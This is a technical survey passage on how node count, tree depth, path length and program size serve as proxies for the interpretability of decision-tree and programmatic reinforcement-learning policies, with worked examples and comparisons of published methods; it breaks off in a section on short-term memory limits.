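# Program size, tree depth and node count as proxies for policy interpretability

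## How the size of a policy is counted

In reinforcement learning and control engineering, a policy is a rule that gives an agent's action for each state. The agent could be a robot, a video game character or the controller of a heating system. The state is whatever the policy takes as input, such as a position and a speed. Neural networks make strong policies, but nobody can look at a few thousand numerical weights and see why the agent chose an action. Some researchers therefore learn policies in forms that a person can, at least in principle, read.

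One such form is the decision-tree policy, a tree of tests on the state with an action at each end point. Another is the programmatic policy, a computer program usually written in a domain-specific language (DSL). A DSL is a small programming language made for the task, and its grammar determines which policies it can express. *Reclaiming the Source of Programmatic Policies* (Carvalho, Tjhia and Lelis, 2024) uses a DSL for Karel the Robot, a grid world originally created for teaching programming. The language has five perceptions (such as whether the cell in front is clear), five actions (such as moving or putting down a marker), and a handful of constructs for loops and branches, but no variables or subroutines. Software parses each program into an abstract syntax tree (AST), a tree of operators and operands, so programs also have nodes that can be counted.

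Papers on learning trees or programs often claim that the result is interpretable, and many support the claim with a count of nodes, leaves, levels, symbols or tests. Researchers use the count as a proxy for human understanding because it is easier to measure.

### Counts as evidence

*Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) sorts evaluations of interpretability into three levels. Application-grounded evaluation tests the model with experts doing their real task. For example, doctors make diagnoses with it, and the experimenter checks whether they catch more errors. Human-grounded evaluation uses a simpler task that lay participants can do. Given an explanation and an input, they may predict the model's output (forward simulation) or, if also shown the output, say what must change to produce a different one (counterfactual simulation). They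 may also choose the better of two explanations. Functionally-grounded evaluation involves no people and uses some formal property of the model as a proxy for the quality of the explanation.

Node counts, depths and program lengths are all forms of functionally-grounded evaluation. Doshi-Velez and Kim consider this level most appropriate once experiments with people have validated the class of model or the measure of complexity. They also allow it when a method is immature or when experiments on people would be unethical. They point out that a paper showing its model is sparser than a rival's assumes someone has already shown, in an experiment with people, that sparsity is desirable, so a node count alone doesn't establish that a policy is interpretable.

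They also proposed, as hypotheses to test, five properties of a method that might affect how well people understand its explanations: the number of "cognitive chunks" (their term for the basic units of an explanation), what form the chunks take (raw sensor values or concepts an expert already has), whether they sit in a hierarchy, how they combine, and how the explanation handles uncertainty. A node count measures only the number of chunks, and only if each node is one chunk to the reader.

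### Counting a tree

The definitions in Chakraborty, Dubslaff and colleagues (2025), *Explaining Control Policies through Predicate Decision Diagrams*, fit most decision-tree policies. A predicate is a single true-or-false test, and in its basic form it compares one state variable with a constant, as in "speed is below 5". Every node of the tree either holds a predicate and has exactly two children, or is a leaf and holds an output. To find the action for a state, one starts at the root, evaluates the predicate there, goes to one child if it is true and to the other if it is false, and repeats this until a leaf comes up. (Some trees use oblique splits, which test a weighted sum of several variables. Such a split is still one node in the count, although it is clearly more work to evaluate by hand.)

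The node count of a decision tree is the total number of tests and leaves. Leaf count is the number of end points, and depth is the number of tests on the longest path from the root to a leaf. *Towards the Formalization of a Trustworthy AI for Mining Interpretable Models* (2025) explains that each leaf corresponds to one rule of the form "if these tests came out this way, take this action", so the leaf count is also the number of rules in the tree.

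In a binary tree, the number of leaves determines the number of tests and the total number of nodes. The smallest tree is a single leaf with no tests. Growing a tree means replacing a leaf with a test that has two new leaves under it, which adds one test and a net one leaf. A tree with L leaves therefore has L − 1 tests and 2L − 1 nodes, whatever its shape. *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* (2026) measures interpretability by the number of leaves, and it would rank its binary trees in the same order if it counted nodes. The reported size still depends on what is counted, since a tree of "size 7" has 7 nodes if size means all nodes and 15 if it means only tests.

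The number of leaves limits a tree's depth but does not determine it. The number of leaves can at most double with each level, so a tree of depth d has at most 2^d leaves, and a tree with L leaves has a depth of at least log2 L, rounded up. The maximum depth is L − 1, reached when all L − 1 tests lie on one path. A tree with 1,000 leaves can therefore have any depth from 10 to 999.

### Two trees for one policy

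In this example, a vehicle observes the gap to the nearest obstacle in metres and its own speed in metres per second. Its policy has four actions and is written below, first as a chain and then as a balanced tree.

```
Chain
if gap > 50:         keep speed
else if gap > 20:    ease off
else if speed < 5:   brake gently
else:                brake hard

Balanced tree
if gap > 20:
    if gap > 50:     keep speed
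    else:            ease off
else:
    if speed < 5:    brake gently
    else:            brake hard
```

The balanced tree and the chain give the same action in every state. Both have 7 nodes (3 tests and 4 leaves), so they are equal by node count. The balanced tree has depth 2 and the chain has depth 3, so anyone who judges by depth will prefer the balanced tree.

Suppose the road is mostly empty. The gap exceeds 50 metres in 90% of the states the vehicle meets and lies between 20 and 50 metres in 5%, while the two braking actions account for 2.5% each. Path length is the number of tests made for a given state. In the balanced tree it is always 2. In the chain it is 1 for the first group, 2 for the second and 3 for the rest, so the chain's average path length is much shorter, at 0.9 × 1 + 0.05 × 2 + 0.05 × 3 = 1.15.

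| | Chain | Balanced tree |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves | 4 | 4 |
| Nodes | 7 | 7 |
| Depth | 3 | 2 |
| Average path length, mostly empty road | 1.15 | 2 |
| Average path length, all four leaves equally common | 2.25 | 2 |

The last row of the table matters as much as the one above it, because average path length depends on the set of states as well as the tree, and changing the states can reverse the ranking. Of these two trees, the chain has the shorter average exactly when more states exit at its first test than reach its third. In heavy traffic, the chain would have the longer average.

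Wu, Hughes and colleagues (2017), in *Beyond Sparsity*, trained neural networks under a penalty that favoured networks a small decision tree could imitate. They measured a tree's size by its average path length over a reference set of training examples, because they wanted a model that a person can step through by hand, and path length is the number of true-or-false checks that person makes. They noted that total node count might penalise an accurate tree that has short paths for most cases and more involved logic for a few outliers.

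A policy has no such fixed set, because the states it encounters depend on where it starts and on its own earlier actions. A vehicle that brakes late, for example, will encounter more small gaps. Two policies on the same task will usually face different mixes of states, so a comparison of their average path lengths reflects both the shape of the trees and the states each policy reaches. The average also hides which states have long paths. In the chain, the 5% of states that take three tests are the ones with an obstacle close ahead, so the short path on the empty road does not help an engineer who wants to audit the emergency braking.

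### Distinct features and distinct predicates

All the counts so far count each test separately, even when several tests use the same feature (state variable). In the example, two of the three tests concern the gap, so both trees use 3 distinct predicates but only 2 distinct features. Tests can also outnumber features on a single path. The chain's path to "brake hard" has 3 tests on 2 features, and the balanced tree's path to "keep speed" has 2 tests on 1 feature. *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees* (2022) uses separate notation for tests and features because a tree can test one feature at several nodes along the same path. *Adaptive Multi-Branching for Shallow Decision Tree Induction* (2026) attributes to Souza and colleagues a published measure that defines the size of an explanation as the number of distinct features on the path.

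Some tests on a path may not be needed to justify the action it leads to. In the balanced tree, the path to "keep speed" tests whether the gap exceeds 20 metres and then whether it exceeds 50. The second condition implies the first, so it alone justifies the action. Path length correctly counts the two tests needed to follow the tree from the root, but it overstates the number of conditions needed to justify the action.

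Repetition also occurs across branches. A full tree of depth 3 that tests the same three predicates in the same order in every branch has 7 tests and 15 nodes, but a reader has only 3 conditions to learn. Chakraborty and colleagues exploit this kind of repetition with predicate decision diagrams. They take the predicates of a learned tree, put them in a fixed order and merge identical sub-diagrams, so that several branches can lead to the same one. On their benchmarks, the diagrams were the same size as the decision trees or smaller in half the cases. They argue that merging helps understanding just as avoiding duplicated code does in software, and they also appeal to Occam's razor.

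Once branches can merge, the formula of 2L − 1 nodes no longer holds. Merging reduces the total number of nodes but leaves every path the same length, so a single decision takes as much work as before. The fixed order of tests can make paths longer, because an ordinary tree can put the most useful test first in each branch. Chakraborty and colleagues concede that this can make the tree's sequences of decisions shorter and possibly easier to understand.

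### Counting a program

A program's size is usually the number of nodes in its AST, and here even the raw number depends on convention. Bashir, Bowling and Lelis, in *Revisiting the Assessment of Programmatic Policy Interpretability*, print this small Karel policy:

```
while frontIsClear:
    putMarker
    move
```

The program makes the robot repeatedly put down a marker and step forward until it faces a wall. Its AST has 4 nodes, one for the loop, one for the loop's condition and one for each of the two actions. Many parsers also represent sequencing as a separate operator with the two actions as its operands, which brings the count to 5.

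Other conventions change the count much more. Carvalho and colleagues define the AST by the grammar, with a terminal symbol (a word that appears in the finished program) at each leaf and a non-terminal (a grammatical category such as "statement" or "condition") at each internal node. Medeiros, Aleixo and Lelis (2022) do the same for a toy language in *What can we Learn Even From the Weakest?*. Under that rule, their one-line program "if b1 then c1" has 7 nodes, while a tree of operators and operands has 3. Deriving the marker-laying policy from the Karel grammar uses 9 non-terminals, which together with the policy's 4 words makes 13 nodes, not counting brackets.

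Researchers who search for programs automatically also limit program size, using still more units. Carvalho and colleagues limit the height of the AST and how many times a program may chain one statement to another. *Synthesizing Programmatic Reinforcement Learning Policies with Large Language Model Guided Search* (2024) gives limits for the same language of 44 tokens of text, 6 statements at the top of the tree and 4 levels of nested control flow. The marker-laying policy has 12 tokens in that notation if each bracket symbol counts as one.

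Differences in counting rules matter little within a single paper that applies one rule throughout, but they make "13 nodes" in one publication hard to compare with "5 nodes" in another. The comparison is even less reliable when the languages also differ, since a policy for marking a corridor would need only one node in a language with a built-in command for that task.

Counts also differ in how much of the policy they cover. *Interpretable Meta-Policies for Neural Decision Making* (2026) compares two systems on the Atari game Seaquest. The older system, NUDGE, has 16 rules with 46 predicates and needs an average of 23.56 condition checks per decision. The newer one, NEXUS, has 2 to 4 rules and needs 2.5 to 3 checks. But NUDGE's rules choose the action itself, while NEXUS's rules only choose which skill to run, and each skill is a neural network that then picks the moves. The paper states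 that its counts leave out these networks. The NEXUS figures therefore support a claim about only the upper layer of the system. A person who traced the checks would know which skill was running but not which move it would make next.

### Three tasks for a reader

The relevant count depends on what a person wants to do with the policy. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) gives the standard account of simulatability, one sense of interpretability. A model is simulatable if a person can take the input and the model and, in reasonable time, step through every calculation that leads to the output. Lipton notes that a decision tree's total size can grow much faster than the length of the path from root to leaf, and suggests that simulatability may come in two kinds, one based on the size of the whole model and the other on the computation for a single output. For example, a balanced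 binary tree with 1,024 leaves has 2,047 nodes, but any one decision takes only 10 tests.

A reader might first want to trace one decision. For example, an accident investigator might have a recorded state and want to know why the vehicle braked. The investigator follows one path from the root to a leaf and can ignore most of the tree. The length of that path measures the work, and the tree's depth is the maximum length.

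An engineer certifying a policy needs to know whether any state leads to a dangerous action, so they have to read every branch. Node count, AST size and the number of distinct predicates are the natural measures for this task. In *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025) apply Lipton's distinction to policies. They use running time as a proxy for how hard it is to follow a single decision, and size in bytes as a proxy for how hard it is to read the whole policy. They criticize earlier work on tree policies for relying on node count alone, since a reader who follows one decision never visits most of the nodes.

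*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) calls a model simulatable if a person can inspect all of it at once and also calculate its output for a given input. It limits the depth of ordinary decision trees to meet both conditions. A depth limit of 3 works for this because the tree can have at most 15 nodes, but a limit of 10 would allow up to 2,047. Lipton thought that a deep enough tree could be less transparent than a compact neural network.

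Lipton was writing mainly about models that make one prediction at a time. A policy acts repeatedly, and each action changes the state it faces next, so a reader may also want to predict its behaviour over many steps, such as whether a vehicle will stop in time or a robot will get out of a maze. Kohler and colleagues note that a human operator might have to read a policy many times before a task is over, and they report running time both per step and summed over whole episodes. Bashir and colleagues tested people's ability to predict behaviour directly, by showing them a program and several videos of an agent and asking which video matched the program.

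For this third task, the reader also has to know how the world responds to each action, which neither the sum of path lengths over an episode nor any other count of the policy's parts includes. On the road, whether "ease off" leads to "brake gently" or straight to "brake hard" depends on the vehicle's brakes and on what the obstacle does, and the seven nodes include neither. Programs can add another difficulty. A Karel program starts once and runs for the whole episode, so its next action depends on the line it has reached as well as on what the robot perceives. In MicroRTS, the strategy game that Bashir and colleagues also used, the program runs from the beginning at every time step.

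However, long behaviour can be easy to predict. If the marker-laying robot starts at one end of an empty six-cell corridor, facing the other end, it will mark the first five cells and leave the sixth bare, because the loop stops as soon as the wall is directly in front of it. Many people will miss the bare cell on a first reading. But someone who understands why it stays bare can immediately predict all 198 actions the robot takes in a hundred-cell corridor, without tracing them.

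## How policy-learning papers use these counts

Reinforcement-learning researchers normally judge a policy by its return, the total reward it collects in an episode. Among those who also want people to be able to read the policy, some only report its size after training, while others make size part of the learning, usually in one of the four ways below. In these, J is a policy's average return and S is its size by the researchers' chosen count.

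| Use of the count | Rule |
|---|---|
| Hard cap | Find the policy with the highest J among those with S ≤ K |
| Penalty | Find the policy with the highest J − λS |
| Growth threshold | Start with the smallest policy and enlarge it only when the expected gain in J exceeds h |
| Pareto front | Keep a policy unless another has at least its return and at most its size, and is strictly better on one of the two |

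Researchers set K, λ or h before training. A Pareto front instead gives them policies of different sizes, so they can choose one after seeing how much each extra node improves performance.

### Counts reported after training

Much of the practice with trees goes back to VIPER, an algorithm by Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*. VIPER uses distillation, which means training a small, simple policy to imitate a large neural one, the teacher. If a tree is fitted only to recordings of the teacher's actions, one mistake may take it to states the teacher never visited, for which it has no training examples. An older method called DAgger (dataset aggregation) addresses this by running the tree, recording what the teacher would do in each state the tree reaches, adding those examples to the data and fitting a new tree.

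VIPER adds a weight for each state, calculated from the teacher's Q-values, which estimate the return from taking each action in that state. The weight is the gap between the value of the teacher's policy in that state and the value of the worst action. It is large when one wrong move loses the game and close to zero when all actions lead to about the same return. In each round, CART, a standard greedy algorithm, grows a tree on the weighted data. After the last round, VIPER returns the best tree from all the rounds.

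Those weights don't take size into account. Researchers use size when they compare the finished trees. Kohler and colleagues (2025), in their comparison of distilled policies, name three papers that use node count as their interpretability metric: the VIPER paper and two later ones. The earlier of those two, *Iterative Bounding MDPs* (Topin, Milani and colleagues, 2021), modifies the task so that testing a variable is itself an action, which lets a neural network do the learning while still producing a tree. (An MDP, or Markov decision process, is the standard mathematical model of a task with states, actions, rewards and transition probabilities.) The other, by Marton and colleagues (2025), presents SYMPOL, which optimizes the tree directly, without a teacher.

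Researchers disagree about whether VIPER's weights produce smaller trees. Vos and Verwer, in *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023), accept that VIPER's trees are significantly smaller than DAgger's but argue that they still fall short of the best trade-off between size and performance. Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues, in *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024), found that on the Atari game Pong, trees from the two methods performed about equally well on average for a given number of nodes. They suggest possible reasons for the different result, including Bastani and colleagues' use of their own implementation of Pong, poor Q-values from the teacher, and a cap on leaves instead of depth. One method may therefore give smaller trees only with a particular teacher and a particular way of stopping the tree's growth.

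A reported count can also describe a different tree from the one that was scored. *ReShap* (2026) prints its distilled trees at a depth of three "for readability", but it measures returns and fidelity to the teacher on the full, unpruned trees. Readers can't tell from a printed tree what the policy does below the first three levels of tests. In two of the Atari cases, the teacher chose the same action throughout the recorded run, so the distilled tree was a single leaf. Such a tree ranks as the most interpretable possible by size, depth or node count, but it doesn't explain why the teacher behaved that way.

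### Hard caps and the return they allow

A cap is the easiest of the four rules to apply, and it makes comparisons fairer because every method has the same size limit. *Optimizing Interpretable Decision Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) limits both its own algorithm, DTPO, and VIPER to 16 leaves (31 nodes).

Imitation can work poorly under a tight cap because the tree has to copy a teacher that had no such limit. Topin and colleagues note that trees perform poorly when no tree approximates the teacher well. It may be better to ignore the teacher and search for the tree with the highest return among those that fit the cap. Vos and Verwer do this for trees of limited depth. *SPOT* (2025) addresses the same problem with branch and bound, a search that discards whole groups of candidates once it can show that none will beat the best found so far.

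A logical specification can also include the cap directly. In *Constrained and Robust Policy Synthesis with Satisfiability-Modulo-Probabilistic-Model-Checking* (2025), the user fixes the number of nodes N. A solver then determines which nodes are leaves and, for each remaining node, which variable it tests, what constant it compares the variable with, and which nodes are its children. One constraint requires (N + 1)/2 of the nodes to be leaves, as in any full binary tree.

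How much return a policy loses when its size is capped depends heavily on the task. INTERPRETER (Kohler et al., 2024) distils a neural teacher into a tree with a capped number of leaves and prints the tree as a Python program. With as few as 16 nodes, these programs could outperform their teachers on classic control tasks (small problems such as balancing a pole) and on the Atari games Asterix, Pong and Space Invaders. At 64 nodes, they matched or beat the teacher on six of eight Atari games and scored close to it on the other two. On simulated robots, they matched the teacher on HalfCheetah and Swimmer but couldn't control Walker2d or Hopper.

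INTERPRETER's nodes, however, are more complex than usual because they use oblique splits that test the difference between two variables, such as the player's current position minus its previous position. When the researchers allowed only single-variable tests, no tree came close to the teacher's performance on the Atari games, even with many nodes. They consider the differences easy to understand because each represents something like a distance or a movement. That is plausible for two positions of the same player, but the search can subtract any variable from any other, and the node count is the same whether or not the result is meaningful.

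A larger allowance does not guarantee a better result. *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* starts from distilled trees with a maximum size of 1,024, before any pruning. Their average returns were:

| Task | Neural teacher | Distilled tree |
|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 500 | 488 |
| MountainCar | −101 | −102 |
| LunarLander | 149 | 233 |
| HalfCheetah | 8,898 | 5,023 |

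Converting the policy to a tree lost almost no return on the first two tasks. On LunarLander, the tree did better than the network it was copying. On HalfCheetah, it lost 44% of the return, although INTERPRETER matched its own teacher there with far smaller trees. The two papers used different versions of the task and possibly different kinds of test, so the cause of the difference is hard to isolate. The description "a tree of 64 nodes" is too vague to predict the return.

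### Growing a tree only when it pays

The algorithm in *Conservative Q-Improvement* (CQI; Roth, Topin and colleagues, 2019) starts with a small tree and splits a leaf only if the expected increase in return is large enough. Older methods added a split whenever doing so would represent the Q-values more accurately. Roth and colleagues objected that greater accuracy is useless if the policy still chooses the same actions.

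The tree begins as a single leaf that covers every state and stores one Q-value per action. CQI then repeats these steps:

1. It finds the leaf for the current state and takes the action with the highest Q-value there, or sometimes a random action in order to explore.
2. It observes the reward and the next state, and updates that leaf's Q-values.
3. It updates a running estimate of how often the agent visits each node.
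4. For every candidate split of the leaf, it updates the Q-values and visit frequencies that the two new leaves would have had.
5. It calculates the gain from the best candidate. If the gain exceeds the threshold h, it makes the split and resets h to its starting value. Otherwise it lowers h slightly.

The gain in step 5 is

```
gain = P × [ v_left  × (best Q on the left  − Q now)
           + v_right × (best Q on the right − Q now) ]
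```

where P is the share of time the agent spends in this leaf, v_left and v_right are the shares that would go to each side, and "Q now" is the leaf's current value for the action just taken. Suppose that the agent spends 20% of its time in a leaf, and that a split would send 70% of those visits to the left, where the best action is worth 1 more than now, and 30% to the right, where it is worth 10 more. The gain is 0.2 × (0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 10) = 0.74.

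Because of the factor P, CQI adds nodes mainly for states the agent visits often. A leaf that the agent visits in 1% of steps needs an improvement twenty times as large as the leaf in the example to justify a split. This is sensible for maximizing return, but it gives the tree the least detail in rare states, such as emergencies.

Roth and colleagues tested CQI on RobotNav, a two-dimensional world in which a robot must reach a goal without hitting obstacles. They compared it with the Pyeatt Method, which splits a leaf when the history of its Q-values looks like a mixture of two distributions. They ran ten trials of 500,000 training steps for each configuration. Returns on this task are negative, so values closer to zero are better.

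| Method | Average tree size (nodes) | Average return |
|---|---|---|
| Pyeatt Method | 194.2 | −75.73 |
| CQI, tuned for return | 20.2 | −18.59 |
| CQI, tuned for size | 7 | −27.20 |

The larger CQI tree had about a tenth of the nodes of the Pyeatt tree and a much better return. When the researchers adjusted the Pyeatt Method to produce trees of 19 to 21 nodes, its return fell to about −102.6, which means it failed to learn the task. So a tree of about 20 nodes can do well on RobotNav, but whether a method finds one depends on how it chooses splits.

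In the last row, the average return is 8.6 points lower with 7 nodes than with 20, mostly because the smaller setting failed to learn in one trial out of ten. The other nine trials averaged −18.825, practically the same as the larger trees, which implies a return of about −102.6 in the failed trial. For this task, the extra 13 nodes made learning more reliable but barely improved a typical run. Roth and colleagues mention similar behaviour in preliminary experiments elsewhere but give figures only for RobotNav.

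Tree size also depends on training length. In the setting tuned for size, the threshold h starts at 10 million and shrinks by a factor of 0.9999 per step, so it takes about 161,000 steps to fall to 1. If the useful splits are worth about 1 each, 500,000 steps leave time for three splits, which make a tree of 7 nodes. Roth and colleagues observed that return collapsed when the starting threshold rose above 100 million, and they likewise explain that training ends before the tree can make the splits it needs. A seven-node result therefore doesn't by itself show that the task needs only seven nodes, because the schedule may have prevented further splits.

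### Penalties and fronts

Roth and colleagues suggested that later work could put size directly into the objective. *BASIL* (2025) does this for policies written as lists of rules, which it improves by evolutionary search. A policy's fitness is its average return minus λ times the number of predicates in all its rules, counting repeats.

The coefficient λ is the penalty per predicate, in units of return, so it can only be interpreted relative to the task. At λ = 1, ten predicates carry a penalty of ten points, which is about 0.1% of the neural teacher's return on HalfCheetah in the pruning experiment and over 10% of the teacher's return of 94 on MountainCarContinuous. Two papers that both use λ = 1 may therefore weigh size against return very differently.

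Even on a single task, one failed trial can change which tree a per-node penalty favours. Of the two CQI settings, the one with the 7-node tree has the better penalised average in the table if λ, the penalty per node, is above roughly 0.65. Without the failed trial, that threshold drops to 0.02.

A more detailed penalty can also include the complexity of each node. *Literati* (Upadhya and Cohen, 2026) uses one for classification rather than control, but its objective would suit policies as well. Its trees can contain splits such as "speed is below 5 or above 20", which an ordinary tree would need two nodes to express. Each split adds λ to the penalty, plus α for every point at which the answer changes, so this one adds λ + 2α, while two ordinary splits add 2λ + 2α. The method also limits tree depth and the number of change points per split, the latter to keep each rule simple enough for people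 to inspect. This prevents an algorithm from shrinking the node count by packing unlimited complexity into each node. The user still has to choose the ratio of λ to α, and nobody knows how many ordinary splits a person would accept in place of one with three change points.

Pareto fronts compare policies without fixing how much performance to give up for a smaller size. On RobotNav the front consists of the two CQI settings, since one has the better return and the other is smaller. The Pyeatt trees are not on the front because both CQI settings beat them on both criteria. *Agentic Discovery of Simple Symbolic Inventory Policies* (2026) uses a front during the search itself. Its policies are formulas for how much stock a business should order, and a large language model (LLM) proposes new formulas by editing existing ones. When the system chooses which formulas to build on, it reserves some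 places for those with the lowest cost and others for those on the Pareto front of cost and complexity. A simple formula can therefore be kept and improved even if a complicated one currently has a lower cost.

The front shows readers how much performance they lose by choosing a simpler policy, which a single "best" policy hides. But it compares the policies' complexity only by the chosen measure. If two formulas perform equally well, the longer one is removed before anyone sees it, even if the shorter one relies on an obscure ratio.

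### Small trees for fully known models

In control engineering, researchers often have a complete MDP, with the probability of every transition written down. Software can then compute an optimal policy exactly, as a table that lists an action for every state, but a table covering a million states is useless to a reader. The tool dtControl converts such tables into decision trees and is designed to keep the trees small. Early tools of this kind reproduced the table exactly because engineers wanted to keep its safety guarantees.

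*Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm* (2026), a guide to Storm, a program that computes policies, includes an example about a fruit-picking game. The default tree for Storm's policy has 15 layers, and the guide calls it "not particularly helpful". One cause is that the tree can only use the predicates it is given, and those were unsuitable. The other is that Storm chooses arbitrarily when several actions are equally good, and the tree has to reproduce those choices.

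The number of nodes a tree needs depends on which predicates it can use. Suppose a policy depends on whether there are more apples than pears, and each count runs from 0 to 10. If the tree can compare the two counts directly, it needs one test and two leaves, 3 nodes in all. If it can only compare one count at a time with a constant, it needs at least 21 leaves, or 41 nodes in all. Each of the 11 possible ties needs its own "no" leaf, because a leaf that covers two different ties also covers some state in which apples are ahead. The 10 states in which apples lead by exactly one need separate "yes" leaves for a similar reason.

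The fruit game required fixing both problems. The guide adds predicates for "this type of fruit has the most remaining" and also lets a second tool, PAYNT, choose any policy that meets the goal, instead of compressing the one Storm had produced. Within a minute, PAYNT found a small tree that amounts to picking the most plentiful kind of fruit, a rule that is easy to remember. But a person had to supply the concept that makes this policy simple, since the new predicates already contain it.

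Allowing the policy to change can make trees much smaller, even without new predicates. In *Small Decision Trees for MDPs with Deductive Synthesis*, Andriushchenko, Češka and colleagues (2025) search for trees of minimal depth that are optimal or nearly so. On a model with 1.5 million states, their method made a given tree 90% smaller and lost only 1% of the optimal performance. This result is probably the best argument for treating size as part of the problem from the beginning.

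*dtControl2+ε* (2026) applies the same idea with a guarantee. The user sets the maximum acceptable loss in performance (ε), and the tool simplifies decisions that hardly affect the outcome, including those in rarely reached states, while keeping the total loss within ε. The guarantee covers only overall performance. Suppose the goal is to avoid a crash, and one run in a thousand reaches a certain state where the wrong action always causes one. Choosing the wrong action there lowers the success rate by 0.1 percentage points, so any ε of at least that size permits it. The smaller tree is easier to read but may be wrong in the states a safety engineer would check.

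### Programs

Like VIPER, early work on programmatic policies used a neural teacher. Verma and colleagues (2018) introduced programmatically interpretable reinforcement learning (PIRL). *From Language Models to Control Policies* (2026) describes PIRL as searching a policy language, guided by a neural oracle. The 2024 INTERPRETER paper criticizes PIRL for being tested only on small toy problems.

LEAPS, which Trivedi and colleagues presented in 2021, moved to the Karel robot language and used no teacher. It first trains a neural network on randomly generated programs so that every program corresponds to a point in a continuous space. It then searches that space for a point whose program has a high return. *Synthesizing Programmatic Reinforcement Learning Policies with Large Language Model Guided Search*, which presents the LLM-GS system, uses the same limits on tokens, statements and nesting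 as LEAPS.

The search needs some limit on program size to run at all, so these limits don't necessarily reflect a judgement about what people can read. LLM-GS publishes the probabilities it uses to generate random pieces of program. A new statement becomes two statements in sequence 50% of the time, a single action 20% of the time, a loop or branch with one body 26% of the time and a branch with two bodies 4% of the time. On average, each statement leads to 1.34 more, so without a limit about 63% of random programs would never stop growing.

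LLM-GS starts by prompting GPT-4 for "simple and short" programs, the only step that favours brevity. A hill-climbing search then replaces random parts of a program and accepts a change only if it raises the return, so it rejects a shorter program with the same return. The paper compares methods by return and by the number of programs they tried, not by program size.

One of its examples shows that even an ordinary program can come close to the limit. In the task DoorKey, the robot must pick up a marker in one room to open a door, then put it down on a second marker in the next room. In GPT-4's draft, the robot walks ahead, turning left at walls, until it finds a marker and picks it up, then repeats the walk and puts the marker down. If each bracket symbol counts as one token, the draft uses 41 of the 44 tokens, although it has only 5 top-level statements and 2 levels of nesting. The search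 then improved the program, partly by replacing the 17-token loop for the second walk with a 9-token loop that repeats "move, turn right, move". To work out where the new loop takes the robot, a reader has to know that a Karel robot turns around when it tries to walk into a wall, a rule that appears nowhere in the program.

Newer work with language models does not always measure size. *Agentic Discovery* records the number of fitted parameters and the structural complexity of each formula, and feeds both back to the model along with the cost. It also collects useful subexpressions in a library for later formulas to reuse. By contrast, *From Language Models to Control Policies* defines success in its analysis of the search as passing a reward threshold, regardless of program length.

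Genetic programming, which breeds programs by mutating and recombining the most successful members of a population, tends to produce bloated programs. *Synthesizing Reactive Character Behaviors for Continuous Games via Programmatic Policy Search* (2026) states that bloated behaviour programs are harder to read and edit, which undermines one of the main reasons for using programs. Researchers often report program sizes for this reason. *Efficient Policy Learning with Hybrid Evaluation-Based Genetic Programming* (2026), on scheduling observation satellites, plots the size of the best policy from each of 10 runs in 16 scenarios, tracks the average size in the population and counts how often each input occurs. It prints two of the policies as formulas and describes their behaviour as counterintuitive, saying that experts would have had trouble arriving at these effective rules from experience.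 Anyone can read the formulas in full, but if they surprise experts, their size doesn't indicate how quickly an expert would see why they work.

Papers can treat greater depth as a drawback or as a merit. *Scheduling That Speaks* (2026) limits its scheduling programs to a depth of 4 because "large programs are hard for humans to understand", while noting that deeper programs can be stronger. *DiPRL* (2026) reports depth to show that its training method can find deeper programs than an earlier one, π-PRL, which has to discard branches at the end of training. DiPRL's programs were deeper on seven of nine tasks and equally deep on the other two. On MountainCar, average depth rose from 1.33 to 3.67. Judged by depth alone, DiPRL would be the less interpretable of the two methods, but the paper presents it as an improvement in learning programmatic policies.

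### The support for readability

Few of these papers include a study with human readers. The table lists the papers that set or report a specific count, with the values they typically use.

| Paper | What it counts | Typical value | People tested? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bastani and colleagues (VIPER) | Nodes | No limit in the algorithm | No |
| Roth and colleagues (CQI) | Nodes | 7 or about 20 | No |
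| *Optimizing Interpretable Decision Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (DTPO) | Leaves | At most 16 | No |
| Kohler and colleagues (INTERPRETER) | Leaves | 16 to 64 nodes in all | Yes |
| Andriushchenko and colleagues | Depth | As small as possible | No |
| *BASIL* | Predicates in all rules | Depends on λ | No |
| *Synthesizing Programmatic Reinforcement Learning Policies with Large Language Model Guided Search* (LLM-GS) | Tokens, statements, nesting | At most 44, 6 and 4 | No |
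| *Scheduling That Speaks* | Program depth | At most 4 | No |

Roth and colleagues are unusually explicit that they "assume" smaller trees are more interpretable. They cite Quinlan's 1987 argument that people cannot comprehend huge decision trees, Michie's report that chess experts struggled to understand a program that explained itself with a complex tree, and Lombrozo's 2007 finding that people prefer simpler explanations, other things being equal. These are reasonable grounds for avoiding enormous trees, but they do not show whether a person understands a robot's policy better with 7 nodes than with 20, which is the comparison the CQI experiments offer. People can also prefer a simple explanation without being able to predict what a policy will do.

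The VIPER paper also argues that software can verify a tree faster than a neural network, but that doesn't show that a person can understand the tree. *Scheduling That Speaks* has ChatGPT explain one of its programs and finds that the model can pick out the important features in the program's conditions. Such an explanation might help someone who has to work with the program, but the exercise doesn't test whether they could have understood the program alone or would notice a mistake in the explanation.

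The pruning paper ranks its trees by number of leaves and lists that choice among its limitations. Citing Freitas, it says that a larger tree could be easier to read than a smaller one if its attributes are clearer. The trees in *ReShap* illustrate how attributes can differ in clarity. The LunarLander trees test the lander's position, velocity, angle and contact with the ground, while the Atari trees test F1 to F16, sixteen features extracted by a neural network. Both kinds of tree are shown at a depth of three, but a reader has to find out what F7 is before they can tell what the Atari agent is reacting to.

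## Description length, memory and the choice of language

Psychologists have found that people can keep only a few items in mind at once. Mathematicians measure an object's complexity by the length of its shortest description. Both ideas give some reason to expect shorter policies to be clearer, although neither is about node counts.

### Limits of short-term memory

*The Magical Number Seven, Plus or Minus Two* (Miller, 1956) reviewed two kinds of experiment that happened to give similar numbers. In one, people heard a single tone and had to say which of a known set it was. They rarely confused tones in sets of up to four but could not reliably tell apart more than about six. In the other, people heard a list at one item per second and repeated it back. They managed about nine binary digits or about five one-syllable words. Miller called it a mistake to treat these as one limit, and only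 the limit on immediate memory has much relevance to reading a policy.

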